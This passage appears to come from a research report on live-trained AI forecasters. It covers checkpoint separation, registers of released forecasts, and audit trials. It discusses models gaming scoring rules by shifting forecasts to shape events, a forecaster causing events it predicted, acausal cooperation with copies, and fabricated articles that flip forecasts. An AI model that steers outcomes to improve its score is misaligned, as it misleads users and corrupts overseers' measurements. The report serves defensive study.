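- **3 March:** The copy makes withheld forecasts on both questions.
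- **5 March:** A user asks A about the strike and receives a forecast of 70%. Nobody asks about the airline.
- **31 March:** Both questions resolve.
- **10 April:** The developer saves the copy as B, publishes it in place of A, and continues training.
- **10 May:** The developer saves the copy again as C and publishes it in place of B.

| Checkpoint and training question | Clean? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
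| B, strike | No | A's forecast was public before the outcome |
| C, strike | No | Retiring A doesn't undo its effect on the strike |
| B, airline | Yes | Nobody released a forecast before the outcome |
| C, airline | Yes | Anything B told users in April came after the outcome |

Suppose the airline question had instead run until 30 April, and B had answered a user's question about it on 15 April. The airline's managers could have read B's answer, so C should not be trained on the outcome, even though the copy's own forecast dates from 3 March, before any release. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave an early version of this rule, which says that after one oracle's answer is hidden, nobody should put the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise the hidden answer may take into account how people will react to the second one.

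Contamination also passes from one checkpoint to the next. If the developer mistakenly trains B on the strike, C inherits the result even if it is never trained on that question, because C starts from B's weights. To fix this, the developer returns to the last clean checkpoint and repeats the training without the strike.

### The register of released forecasts

No published account seems to describe a forecasting pipeline that follows the separation rule, and Han and colleagues mention no separate published model in FutureWorld. The procedure below is therefore a proposal, although parts of it have precedents.

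The developer keeps a register of every released forecast. Each entry records the question and its resolution rules, the forecast and any published reasoning, the checkpoint, the time of release, the audience and the date of resolution. The register includes forecasts made in ordinary conversation, such as when a user asks whether to book a ferry for Friday and the model mentions a likely strike. A developer who publishes the model's weights can't keep a complete register, because other people can then produce forecasts themselves. The safe course is to assume that a forecast has been released for every question those people might ask whose outcome a forecast could influence.

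Before the first rollout, the pipeline compares each new training question with the register. It has to catch related questions that share few words, such as "Will dockworkers walk out?" and "Will the port close on Friday?" The small *embedding model* that groups similar questions in FutureWorld can help, because it turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. A developer who releases 500 forecasts a day has 30,000 entries after 60 days, which makes 15 million pairs with a day's 500 training questions. If the embedding model picks the 20 closest entries for each question, only 10,000 pairs remain. A language model then judges whether the released forecast in each pair could have affected the training question's outcome, using the same criteria as the question screen. A separate search for shared people, companies and places helps to catch causal links between questions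 that the embedding model doesn't match.

The pipeline repeats the comparison after the question resolves and before computing the reward, in case the published model has discussed the event in the meantime. Resolved questions also need this check, since earlier published forecasts may have influenced their outcomes.

The register also needs a waiting period, because a forecast can have effects after its question resolves. A forecast of a dock strike may lead importers to fill their warehouses, which affects prices for weeks. The developer could exclude related questions until, say, 30 days after the strike question resolves, and choose a longer period for events with slower effects.

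### Promoting a checkpoint

*Promotion* is the step at which a trained checkpoint becomes the published model. The developer first freezes the checkpoint and lists every outcome used to compute its reward or the reward of any checkpoint it descends from. The pipeline then checks this list against the register again. An auditor should be able to repeat the check from stored records.

The candidate and the current published checkpoint then forecast the same new questions in private. If their forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points on events with a 30% chance, measuring the difference between their Brier scores with a standard error of 0.0025 takes about 1,350 questions. At FutureWorld's rate of 322 scored questions a day, that is about four days.

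The published model's public record is a poor basis for this decision, because readers' reactions can make the model look better or worse than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a medical model can harm patients while still distinguishing well between those at high and low risk. A useful model can also look worse once doctors act on it. For this reason, *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* criticises a 2019 US Food and Drug Administration proposal to let developers update medical models already in use if they monitor performance.

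### Checking the dates in a real case

Levy entered one of his trained checkpoints in Metaculus competitions in March 2026. He says the training questions had resolved before Metaculus' Spring 2026 tournament opened, except for a few that resolved in January. He also makes an exception for a checkpoint trained on market prices. If March was his first release, training outcomes from January or earlier satisfy the separation rule, but the checkpoint trained on prices would need its own check.

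An auditor should ask for the date of each question. Levy's last two checkpoints trained partly on Metaculus' Fall 2025 tournament. According to Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, most of those questions were due to resolve between 1 and 20 January, while the Spring tournament began on 5 January. Some of the training outcomes may therefore have come after the first Spring questions opened. This could leak information into a test on Spring questions, but the model didn't influence those outcomes, because Levy's entry came later.

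The rule would matter more for Levy's next checkpoint. According to Metaculus, the Spring tournament had 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May. If Levy trained on them, as he did on the Fall questions, the reward could depend on events that his own entry had already forecast. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* requires each bot to post its reasoning beside its forecast. Metaculus has sometimes hidden this reasoning until a question closed, so a register entry needs both the submission date and the date when others could read the reasoning.

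Most of these questions would probably pass the check. One bot in a field of 173 is very unlikely to have changed how many cars Tesla delivered. The question of whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March deserves a closer look because a few people could decide the outcome, though they had little reason to be influenced by a bot's forecast.

Questions from one season can still be resolving after the next season opens. Metaculus (2026) scheduled the Summer tournament to open on 18 May but allowed until 31 May for late resolutions of Spring questions. A developer who replaced the published checkpoint on 18 May would still have to check those late outcomes against the old checkpoint's forecasts.

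### What the separation costs

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Performative Learning Theory* a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. Under the separation rule, a developer who publishes forecasts of events that those forecasts could influence gives up learning from those events.

Users also get an older model. If the developer promotes a checkpoint every 30 days after a four-day test, the published model is between 4 and 34 days behind, or 19 days on average. FutureWorld gives some idea of what this costs early in training. Han and colleagues compared each original model with its version after eight days of training, on one day of a benchmark scored from 0 to 100:

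| Model | Original | After eight days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 13.57 | 34.53 | +20.96 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.00 | 43.72 | +43.72 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 54.96 | 52.08 | −2.88 |

For the DeepSeek model, each day of lag lowered the score by about 2.6 points on average. The original Qwen2.5 model scored zero because it rarely followed the answer format, so its gain is weak evidence of better forecasting. An eight-day lag would not have lowered the score of the Qwen3 model, which started out strongest, on this test. These figures are very rough because the benchmark has at most 50 questions a day, and Han and colleagues chose relatively easy ones for this comparison. The general improvement on the 500-question test is better evidence that lag reduces performance to some degree.

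Lag should matter less once the model has learned the basics. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model averaged 0.875 over six years without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. A forecaster that can search the web also gets fresh news when its weights are old. Promoting a mature forecaster monthly or quarterly therefore seems reasonable, while a new one may need promotion every week.

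Running two models adds little expense if they are small. Han and colleagues trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two A100 graphics processors. Keeping a second set of weights ready for use costs considerably more with a very large model.

The lost training questions are mainly about the topics that users ask about most. If 205 of FutureWorld's 2,047 daily candidate questions are political and the register excludes 100 of them, the whole pool shrinks by only about 5%, but its political part shrinks by about half. Han and colleagues found in a four-day trial that models generally did better when they trained on more questions per day, so losing many questions on one topic may well slow progress on it. Questions about political events from before the developer first published forecasts can replace some of the lost ones.

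The model also can't learn from its own public mistakes on influenceable events. Some of these are real mistakes, such as misreading a union's voting rules, and excluding them removes useful training data. Others only look like mistakes because people heeded a warning and prevented what the model predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated doctors who treat patients because a model predicts a bad outcome. The more often the doctors intervened, and the better the treatment worked, the less accurate the model appeared, although its predictions hadn't changed. As with the pre-eclampsia score, training on such apparent mistakes would teach a forecaster to stop giving useful warnings.

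One alternative is to keep the affected outcomes and tell the model what the earlier forecast was. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) calls this *prediction conditioning*, and in simulations based on breast cancer data it could improve accuracy greatly. But the experimenters could also make the same model steer patients towards a chosen outcome by changing only the rule for using its output. A forecaster trained this way would learn how each possible published number changes the event, which is what it would need to know to influence events deliberately.

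## Influence that survives withholding, delay and separate models

Seven channels of influence remain even if a developer withholds every scored forecast until its question resolves, publishes only a frozen checkpoint, and checks each training question against a register of released forecasts. Most let forecasts affect the outcomes or scores that shape the model, and there is at least partial evidence for the first five. The last two concern what the model might do without any reward for influence, and they rest mainly on argument.

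| Channel | What it does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Rewards influence on events | Businesses often act on forecasts automatically, but there seem to be no studies of sealed AI forecasts |
| Other forecasters | Adds their influence to the outcomes | AI forecasters follow single news articles, but the experiments did not test published forecasts |
| Market prices as labels | Rewards influence on prices | Small trades can move thinly traded markets for weeks |
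| Selection by public score | Favours models that happen to influence events | Simple simulations |
| Archived outcomes | Trains the model on a record that earlier forecasts shaped | Known in medicine, but of unknown size in forecasting archives |
| Accuracy as a goal | May lead the model to use influence after release | Argument only |
| Similar copies | May restore the incentive despite withholding | One toy experiment with a different kind of algorithm |

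### Internal use

A sealed forecast can change an event if anyone inside the organisation, or any partner with access, acts on it before the question resolves. The embargo procedure therefore counts staff as readers, but software that acts on forecasts is easier to overlook. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026) point out in *When Prediction Shapes the Future* that developers increasingly build forecasts to trigger actions directly. For example, a demand forecast may reorder stock, and a forecast of electricity use may set prices, which then change how much people use.

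Suppose a chain of shops seals its forecasts but forgets that its ordering program can still read them. The program reorders any product whose forecast chance of running out is at least 30%. One product has a 40% chance of running out without an order and 5% with one. An honest forecast of 40% triggers the order and gets an expected Brier score of 0.17 (lower is better). A forecast of exactly 30% also triggers the order and scores 0.11, while 29% doesn't trigger it and scores 0.25. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 30%, which is wrong whether or not the chain places the order.

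Xie and colleagues set out a research agenda and report no experiments. No published study seems to measure how often staff or traders act on sealed forecasts from a language model, so influence by this path is plausible, but its size is unknown.

The developer can reduce the risk by listing every person and program that can read the store or query the model, then removing access for any that can affect the events being forecast. After an embargo lifts, an auditor can compare the forecasts with the company's orders and trades during the embargo. A close match is a reason to check the access logs, but it isn't proof that the forecasts influenced the trading, because the traders and the forecaster may have reacted to the same news. Partners are harder to audit, so it is safest to give them no access to the model during training.

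### Other companies' forecasters

Withholding a forecast doesn't stop other companies from publishing theirs. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have an oracle that predicts semiconductor prices as if nobody will read its answer. Each oracle still has to account for people reading the other's answer, so the two may end up at a fixed point even though each company withholds the forecasts it scores.

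The medicine shortage example from the discussion of random withholding shows how this could happen. The chance of a shortage is 30% plus half the published forecast, because pharmacies stockpile when they read a warning. A single forecaster that learns only from withheld forecasts learns to forecast 30%. Suppose instead that two companies each withhold a random 10% of their forecasts, and that pharmacies react the same way to either company's forecast. When one company withholds its forecast, the other still publishes nine times in ten, so each model learns to predict how pharmacies will react to the other's forecast. If both models start at 30%, both forecasts rise to 43.5%, then to about 49.6%, and eventually settle at about 54.5%.

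Neither model earns a reward for causing shortages, since its own withheld forecast doesn't affect the pharmacies. But the companies no longer learn the probability of a shortage when nobody publishes a forecast, which was the purpose of random withholding. They could recover it by sharing one random draw, so that both withhold forecasts of the same events. Both models would then learn to answer 30%. This requires rivals to cooperate, and it doesn't remove the influence of forecasts from companies that don't take part.

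Forecasters can also affect one another by reading each other's work. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) provides the best evidence of how easily published text changes their forecasts. For each of 183 questions about stocks and 308 from prediction markets, a language model wrote a news report of an invented event that supported a chosen answer. When this report was the first of five passages the forecaster read, it reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had favored the opposite answer.

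Two comparisons suggest that the invented event caused most of this change. Running the forecaster again without the report reversed only 17% of opposing stock forecasts. A genuine article in the same position changed the call (up, down or too small a move to act on) in 22% of stock forecasts, compared with 64% for the fake one. Doubts about the invented event appeared in the forecasters' written reasoning in only about 5% of cases.

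In practice, a forecaster has to find the article first. Simple systems that searched once found it in 2% to 15% of runs on stock questions. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, which search many times for each question. The rebuilt systems found the article in 88% and 90% of runs and reversed 33% and 41% of opposing stock forecasts. Some of those forecasts might have changed anyway, since one simple system reversed 20% of its opposing forecasts when it hadn't found the article.

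These results show that forecasters can put great weight on a single report they cannot check, but not that they would follow another AI's published probability. The fake articles described new events and offered no forecast, whereas "70% chance of a strike" describes no event and may look like mere opinion. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding market prices made leading models less accurate, so forecasters do make some use of published probabilities. A published forecast with several paragraphs of persuasive reasoning might have more effect than a bare number, but the fake-article study tested neither. It also didn't measure whether the changed forecasts affected any stock price or election, so its percentages don't estimate how strongly forecasts influence outcomes.

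Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a similar weakness in forecasters built on small open models. One fake article moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line, and ten moved 89%. Labelling the articles as coming from major news agencies rather than obscure websites made almost no difference. If models treat published forecasts the same way, a forecast repeated on many minor websites could have a large effect on their predictions.

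A partial remedy is to make a separate forecast from each document and take the median. In Lu and Zhang's tests, this reduced the share of forecasts changed by one fake article to 18%, not far above the 12–13% that changed by chance. When there was no attack, it also improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. But five fake articles still changed 52% of forecasts. The method would therefore give some protection against one rival's forecast, but much less against a forecast that many sites repeat. A developer could also remove other AI systems' forecasts from search results during live training, though this would remove some useful evidence.

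### Market prices as labels

A developer may score forecasts against a market price instead of the event's outcome, because prices are available immediately and are less noisy than a single yes-or-no result. Xu and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between variance and bias.

Levy tested the advantage of less noisy labels on school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model learned from the correct answers. Another learned from random labels of 0 or 100, like the outcomes of events, which Levy drew by treating each answer as the percentage chance of getting 100. After 512 examples, the first model gave the correct answer about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. Part of this difference may come from dividing rewards by their spread, which Levy later acknowledged was a flaw.

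Levy then trained models on the current prices of 512 busy Polymarket questions that had not yet resolved. Before the model made each forecast, he collected the price together with the news summary the model would read. The forecast therefore couldn't change its own label, even though the event was still in the future.

Lee and colleagues suggest rewarding a forecast according to a later market price, so that developers can train on questions that have no outcome yet. This creates a risk because traders who act on a published forecast could move that price. A question screen that checks only whether a forecast could affect the event would miss this.

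Suppose the price in a thinly traded market implies a 30% chance of an event, and the published model's forecast is 50%. Traders who follow the model push the price to 42%, which becomes the training label. The published forecast is 8 percentage points from the label, while an honest forecast of 30% is 12 points away. A pipeline that compares rollouts within a group would reward the published forecast, because the price has moved more than halfway towards it. The threshold is the same as for outcomes, β = 0.5, but a few traders can cross it far more easily in a small market than in an election. If the published model is separate from the training copy, the pipeline rewards the copy for agreeing with the published model.

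Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how long a bet's effect on a market price can last. They placed bets on Manifold, a site that used play money convertible into charitable donations. Across 817 markets, they randomly pushed the price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five, or left it alone. No push cost more than about $2. The gap between the first two groups started at ten points and was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

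This is good evidence that small trades can change a price label for weeks, at least in markets of this size (27 traders on average). It doesn't show how often people trade on AI forecasts. Markets were harder to move if they had more traders or more activity, or if another forecasting site covered the same question. Rasooly and Rozzi got broadly similar results in a smaller follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars.

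The scoring rule can also give a model an incentive to push the price towards 0 or 1. Levy used *cross-entropy*, a logarithmic score that depends on the price as well as on the forecast's error. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that exactly matches a price of 50% scores −0.69, while one that exactly matches a price of 10% scores −0.33. Subtracting the group's average reward cancels this incentive, because every rollout in the group has the same label. Using the squared difference between forecast and price avoids it altogether, because a perfect match always scores zero.

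The simplest remedy, from Levy, is to store the price before the model makes its forecast. A developer who needs later prices should use busy markets, and only for questions on which nobody has released a related forecast. Final training on real outcomes is still useful, because a model that learns only to match prices will struggle to beat the market. This training also limits the damage if someone manipulates a market to mislead the models that learn from it, a risk that Lee and colleagues raise.

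### Choosing models by their public scores

Even if no weight update rewards influence, a developer can reward it by choosing among finished models. Suppose a developer enters several checkpoints in public tournaments and keeps the one with the best score. If that checkpoint scored well partly because its forecasts changed events, the developer has unknowingly selected for influence. Hudson lists this kind of selection as one route to influence-seeking.

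Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the effect in simulations. In one test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stopped varying on the next step and became easy to predict. The model could therefore score better later by making a worse prediction now.

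With ordinary gradient training, models almost never learned to make the future easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many models at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, models often learned to do so, especially when the population was large. The scoring had not changed, but the selection step favoured models that were doing well at the time, including those benefiting from their own earlier predictions.

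The same method had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article made users more interested in its topic. Selection improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in models with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that the problem may not appear in weak models.

Forecasting tournaments offer some natural protection. All the entrants usually forecast the same events, so making an event more predictable helps rivals too. Weak influence is also hard to detect from scores. In the concert example, the best distorted forecast improved the expected Brier score by 0.0027. A model's average score on 300 such questions has a standard error of about 0.011, four times as large, so chance would usually determine which checkpoint scored best. Strong influence is a greater concern because at β = 0.4 the gain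 was 0.03, which 300 questions could reveal. Repeated selection among many checkpoints could eventually favour even weak influence.

A developer can avoid most of this by choosing checkpoints by their scores on resolved questions or on withheld forecasts that satisfy the separation rule. The company can still report public scores, as long as nobody uses them to decide which model to keep. Customers can still choose between companies by their public records, and companies with influential forecasts may gain from that.

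### Archives that earlier forecasts shaped

Training on resolved questions prevents the model from changing its own labels, but earlier forecasts may already have changed them. For example, Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chipmakers later used this prediction, known as Moore's law, to plan their research. Historical data on chip progress therefore partly reflect the industry's efforts to meet a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the tendency of forecasts to shape what they predict among the limitations of current methods.

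Archives can also omit events that forecasts prevented, as with the pre-eclampsia score. Suppose a shop's model warns of a shortage in 200 weeks. Without restocking, the product would have run out in 120 of them, or 60%. The shop restocks each time and prevents nine in ten of these shortages, so the archive contains only 12. A new model that learns from the sales records alone will put the risk in such weeks at 6%. If the shop trusts the new model and stops restocking, the risk returns to 60%.

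The new model gets no reward for influencing these past events, but it learns the wrong probabilities for a world in which people stop reacting to the old forecasts. It may also learn how people react to forecasts, which would help a model influence them later. Medical studies, such as those on updating risk scores, give good reason to take this bias seriously, but its size in archives of forecasting questions is unknown. The bias is probably small for most sports results and larger for a company's internal projects.

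Xie and colleagues propose recording how forecasts led to actions. For each outcome, the record would include:

- the data available at the time, the model version and its forecast;
- the rule that turned the forecast into an action, and the action itself;
- any human override or other constraint;
- what happened afterwards.

These records show where a forecast may have mattered, but not what would have happened without it. Stable demand and a prevented shortage can produce the same sales figures. To estimate what would have happened, the developer needs either an experiment that varies the action or assumptions about how the action works. For older archives that lack such records, the developer can at least mark questions that had prominent public forecasts and test whether leaving those questions out changes the trained model.

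### A model that has learned to seek accuracy

The next channel doesn't require any mistake in the training data. Rubi and Johannes argue that training on past events leaves a forecaster's objective *underspecified*, meaning that several objectives would produce the same behaviour in training. The model might learn to report its estimate of the probability, or to give whichever forecast has the best expected score. On past events, a proper scoring rule makes these two forecasts identical, so training rewards both objectives equally.

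Once people read the forecasts, a model that optimizes for the best score can give different forecasts from one that simply reports probabilities. In the bank-run example, which had three fixed points, the score-optimizing model would avoid 60%. Simply reporting probabilities doesn't favor any of the three, so something else must determine which one the other model gives.

Another possible objective is to be right in hindsight. A model with this objective might forecast a strike and later, given the chance, try to cause it. Training on past events never gives the model that chance, so it neither rewards nor discourages this behaviour.

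Rubi and Johannes call a forecaster *myopic* if it chooses each forecast only for its accuracy on that question. A forecaster that tried to maximize its total accuracy might accept a bad score today to get easier questions tomorrow. A myopic forecaster wouldn't do this, but it could still influence the event it is currently forecasting. Rubi and Johannes think that training may produce myopic forecasters by default, but they know of no reliable way to ensure it.

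There are several reasons to doubt that present forecasters seek influence in this way. Reporting a probability is simpler than calculating how every possible report would change the event and then choosing the best report. Since the extra calculation brings no extra reward in training, Rubi and Johannes expect simple reporting to have an advantage. Most forecasting rollouts also cover only one question, with no memory of other forecasts and little information about who will read the answer. In Krueger and colleagues' first test, ordinary gradient training almost never produced models that exploited influence, even when it was available.

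These reasons are weaker for more capable agents. Before forecasting training begins, a language model has already been trained on text about self-fulfilling prophecies, and its developers may also have trained it on tasks that reward reaching a goal by whatever steps work. The extra calculation may then need little new learning. An agent that keeps notes on its open forecasts and can act before learning the results also has far more opportunity to seek influence. The concern is still a conjecture, but we can infer little about such agents from small forecasters that answer single questions.

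A developer can limit the opportunity for influence by running each question separately, without a list of other open forecasts, and by removing the model's access to tools once it has answered. Rubi and Johannes also suggest training the model to predict what would happen if people read a simpler system's forecast instead of its own. For example, a developer could publish a forecast based only on how often similar events happened in the past, withhold the stronger model's forecast, and score the withheld forecast against the outcome. Users would then have only the simpler forecast on those questions.

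### Similar copies of the same model

The last channel arises when a model's reasoning takes into account that a similar copy is answering the same question in public. Suppose the training copy is considering forecasting a 60% chance of a strike. It might infer that the public copy, which is nearly identical, has probably also given 60%, and that people are already reacting to that number. The private forecast is evidence of the public one, though it doesn't cause it.

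A model that chose its forecasts on this basis could again have the incentive that withholding was meant to remove. In the concert example, it would assume that if it chooses 0.233, the published copy has also chosen 0.233, with the same effect on ticket sales. It would therefore make the same calculation as if its own forecast had been published. Rubi and Johannes call such a forecaster *acausal* because it considers what its answer indicates as well as what its answer causes. They warn that even a short-sighted forecaster could then cooperate with its copies by giving forecasts that help the whole group score well.

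The closest experimental evidence comes from Krueger and colleagues' second test, in which an agent repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. If the agent cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The learning algorithm was set to optimize only the current round's reward, so the agent should never have cooperated. Agents trained with ordinary policy gradients behaved as intended, but those trained with *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each move from past rewards, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

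It did so because the agent usually repeated its last move. Most of its cooperative moves followed another cooperative move and earned 0, while most of its selfish moves followed another selfish move and earned −0.5. So cooperating seemed better, although switching to the selfish move would always have earned more in the current round. The algorithm treated a correlation between successive moves as an effect of the current move. An agent can therefore behave as if its choice were evidence about other choices without having any theory about copies.

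This probably does not carry over to present forecasters. Their pipelines generally use policy gradients, which passed the test. GRPO also compares several forecasts on the same question while the published copy's answer stays fixed, so a forecast gets no reward just for resembling that answer unless the answer has moved the event closer to it. A language model could still reason about its copies in text, but Rubi and Johannes only argue that this is possible and report no experiment. They hope that training will favour models that consider only what their answers cause, but note that a capable acausal model could behave identically until it had something to gain.

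One partial remedy is to publish forecasts from a different model family, so that the training copy's answer is less informative about the public one, though models trained on similar data may still give similar answers. A second is to show the training copy the published forecast before it answers, so that its own answer gives it no further information about what readers have seen. However, if the developer also trains on the resulting outcomes, the copy can learn how published forecasts change events, which the separation rule is meant to prevent.

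## Testing whether forecasts have influenced outcomes

To find out whether any of these channels is at work, an auditor has to test separately whether released forecasts change events and whether the model has learned to exploit that. Either can happen without the other, since readers may react strongly to a forecaster that only reports its honest estimate, and a forecaster may have learned to shade its numbers even if readers ignore them.

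### A randomised release trial

The most direct way to measure influence on events is to release forecasts at random and compare the outcomes:

1. The model forecasts every question. The pipeline stores each forecast beside a reference probability, such as a betting price or the frequency of similar events in the past.
2. A random draw releases half the forecasts and hides the rest until their questions resolve.
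3. A resolver who can see neither the forecasts nor the draw determines the outcomes.
4. The auditor counts how often events went the forecast's way, which means YES if the forecast was above the reference and NO if it was below.

Suppose past records suggest that 20% of a set of concerts will sell out, and the model forecasts 30%. If 30% of the concerts with hidden forecasts sell out, the model's forecast was more accurate than the estimate from past records. If 35% of those with released forecasts sell out, releasing the forecasts caused the extra five percentage points.

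As with random withholding, a single random draw should assign every question about an event to the same group. The auditor should also compare how many outcomes are missing from each group. If released forecasts lead organisers to postpone events, the released group will have more missing outcomes, and the groups will no longer be comparable.

### How many questions the trial needs

Two groups of events will differ a little by chance. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a chosen size (the power). If events go the forecast's way at rate a in one group and b in the other, each group then needs about

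7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

questions. For a rise from 30% to 35%, that is 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370. The last column below assumes FutureWorld's 322 resolved questions a day, split between the two groups.

| Effect of release | Questions per group, starting from 30% | Questions per group, starting from 50% | Days needed, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | 385 | 2 |
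| 5 points | 1,370 | 1,560 | 9 |
| 2 points | 8,400 | 9,800 | 52 |
| 1 point | 33,300 | 39,200 | 207 |

A pipeline that already withholds a random 10% of forecasts for training can use the same split for this trial. Because the groups are unequal, detecting a five-point effect takes about 7,400 questions in total, or 23 days instead of nine.

The trial needs more questions if several are about the same event. With five questions per event and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, it needs 2.2 times as many. Adjusting for the stored forecasts reduces the number needed, because the forecasts explain some of the variation in outcomes. If their average Brier score is 0.15, detecting a five-percentage-point effect takes about 980 questions per group instead of 1,370.

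Detecting an effect on market prices takes far fewer questions than detecting one on outcomes, because prices vary less than yes-or-no outcomes. Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that three groups of 283 markets would give them a 90% chance of detecting a three-point difference in price after a week. For the same chance of detecting a three-point difference in outcomes, each group would need about 5,000 questions. But a price can move towards a forecast because traders learned something from it, even if the event is no more likely than before.

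### Varying the forecast to measure β

A release trial measures the effect of the model's current forecasts, which may be a poor guide to β, the influence strength. In the linear model, publishing the honest forecast leaves the event's probability unchanged, so a trial of an honest forecaster could show no effect even if a dishonest forecast would have changed that probability a lot.

To estimate β, the developer has to vary the published number. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed some prices up and others down. Comparing the two groups doubled the difference they had to detect, which made it their most powerful test. Publishing deliberately false forecasts would mislead users, but a model's rollouts already give different forecasts for the same question. The developer can release one randomly chosen rollout per question, and the auditor can check whether events happen more often when the released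 forecast is higher than the average across that question's rollouts.

If released rollouts typically differ from that average by ten percentage points, and events happen about 30% of the time, detecting a β of 0.2 takes roughly 4,100 questions, or 13 days. If they differ by only five points, detecting the same β takes 16,500 questions, or 51 days. This design hides no forecasts from users, but the developer must keep the trial's questions out of training.

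### Performative power

These trials measure what researchers who study digital platforms call performative power. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines it as the largest average change a firm could cause in its users by choosing among a given set of actions. *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the idea to traffic, where performative power is how far a platform could change traffic patterns by changing its published predictions.

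The effect of any single action is a lower bound on performative power. A release trial therefore gives only a lower bound, because a model trying to influence events might choose more effective forecasts than the ones in the trial. Hardt and colleagues also prove that performative power limits how much a firm can improve its accuracy score by steering people instead of learning about them. If no forecast the model could publish would have much effect on outcomes, training has little influence to reward.

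Measured effects vary widely. In one case that Hardt and colleagues analyse, showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second gained 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of 21% over the second slot's usual rate.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) found much larger effects in web search. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results, and 85 volunteers used it for five months, producing about 57,000 clicks. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half.

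Two details of their method would suit a release trial. Anyone who repeated a search got the same arrangement, and similarly, all questions about an event should share one draw. The researchers also excluded data from each volunteer's first four days, in case people behaved differently while still aware of taking part.

Forecasts will usually have much weaker effects than these. Clicking on a search result takes almost no effort, and the person who sees the results is the one who clicks, whereas most readers of an election forecast can do very little to affect the election. The researchers had also approached the volunteers personally, so even the search figures may not hold for everyone.

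### Large effects that an average can hide

In the search study, moving the top result down a place and showing ads and a shopping box cut its click rate by about 25 percentage points, or 66%. Shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2% of cases, however, so a drop of that size in those cases would lower the average click rate across all searches by less than one percentage point.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which examines political prediction markets, argues that a public forecast can help a leading candidate in some conditions and hurt the candidate in others, for example if supporters stay home because victory looks certain. If releasing forecasts raised the chance of the predicted outcome by ten percentage points in half the races and lowered it by ten in the other half, the average effect in the trial would be zero.

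The auditor should therefore test the questions that the screen flagged as influenceable separately from the rest, and split them into likely self-fulfilling and likely self-defeating cases. Suppose the screen flags 15% of questions, and releasing the forecasts changes the probability of those events by 20 percentage points and doesn't affect the others. The average effect across all questions is then three points, which takes about 7,500 questions, or 23 days, to detect. By testing only the flagged questions, the auditor would detect the effect after about 180 of them, or four days.

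The auditor has to choose these groups before seeing any outcomes. With ten independent groups and no real effects, at least one group has a 40% chance of looking significant at the 5% level. Comparing groups with one another takes even more data. Rasooly and Rozzi's price changes faded by 33% within a week in markets with many traders and by 17% in those with few. Even with 817 markets, this difference narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

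### Has the model learned to exploit its influence?

Tests of the model's behaviour can be much cheaper than release trials, because many of them don't need to wait for outcomes.

In one test, the auditor gives the model the same question and evidence twice, changing only a line that says whether its forecast will be published. If the difference between the two answers typically varies by ten points across questions, about 200 questions are enough to detect an average shift of two points. The auditor should try several wordings and include questions about the weather or other events that no reader can change.

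Publication may change the probability of the outcome, so a shift in the forecast isn't proof of manipulation. In the medicine example, where the chance of a shortage is 30% plus half the published forecast, an honest model should forecast 30% if nobody will read its answer and 60% if pharmacies will. A model seeking the best Brier score would forecast 100%, because publishing that raises the chance of a shortage to 80% and improves the expected score from 0.24 to 0.20. The test is therefore whether the model's forecast goes past the honest answer.

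This test can also miss a habit of shading forecasts regardless of what the notice says. A model may develop this habit if every forecast in training was released and no prompt mentioned the release.

**Comparing forecasts before and after live training.** To check whether live training has taught a model a habit of influencing outcomes, an auditor can give checkpoints saved before and after training the same questions and stored evidence. The accuracy test that Han and colleagues ran on their daily checkpoints could be used for this if the auditor labelled each question as influenceable or a control. Suppose that after training, forecasts fall by three points on influenceable questions and by one point on controls. General learning could explain one point of the fall on influenceable questions, and the auditor would investigate the other two.

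The control questions may differ from the influenceable ones in other ways, such as topic. A stronger test is to train a second model from the same starting weights, on the same questions and in the same way, but keep its forecasts hidden until the questions resolve. If only the model with released forecasts develops the extra shift, releasing them is the likely cause. A second training run is affordable for models as small as FutureWorld's.

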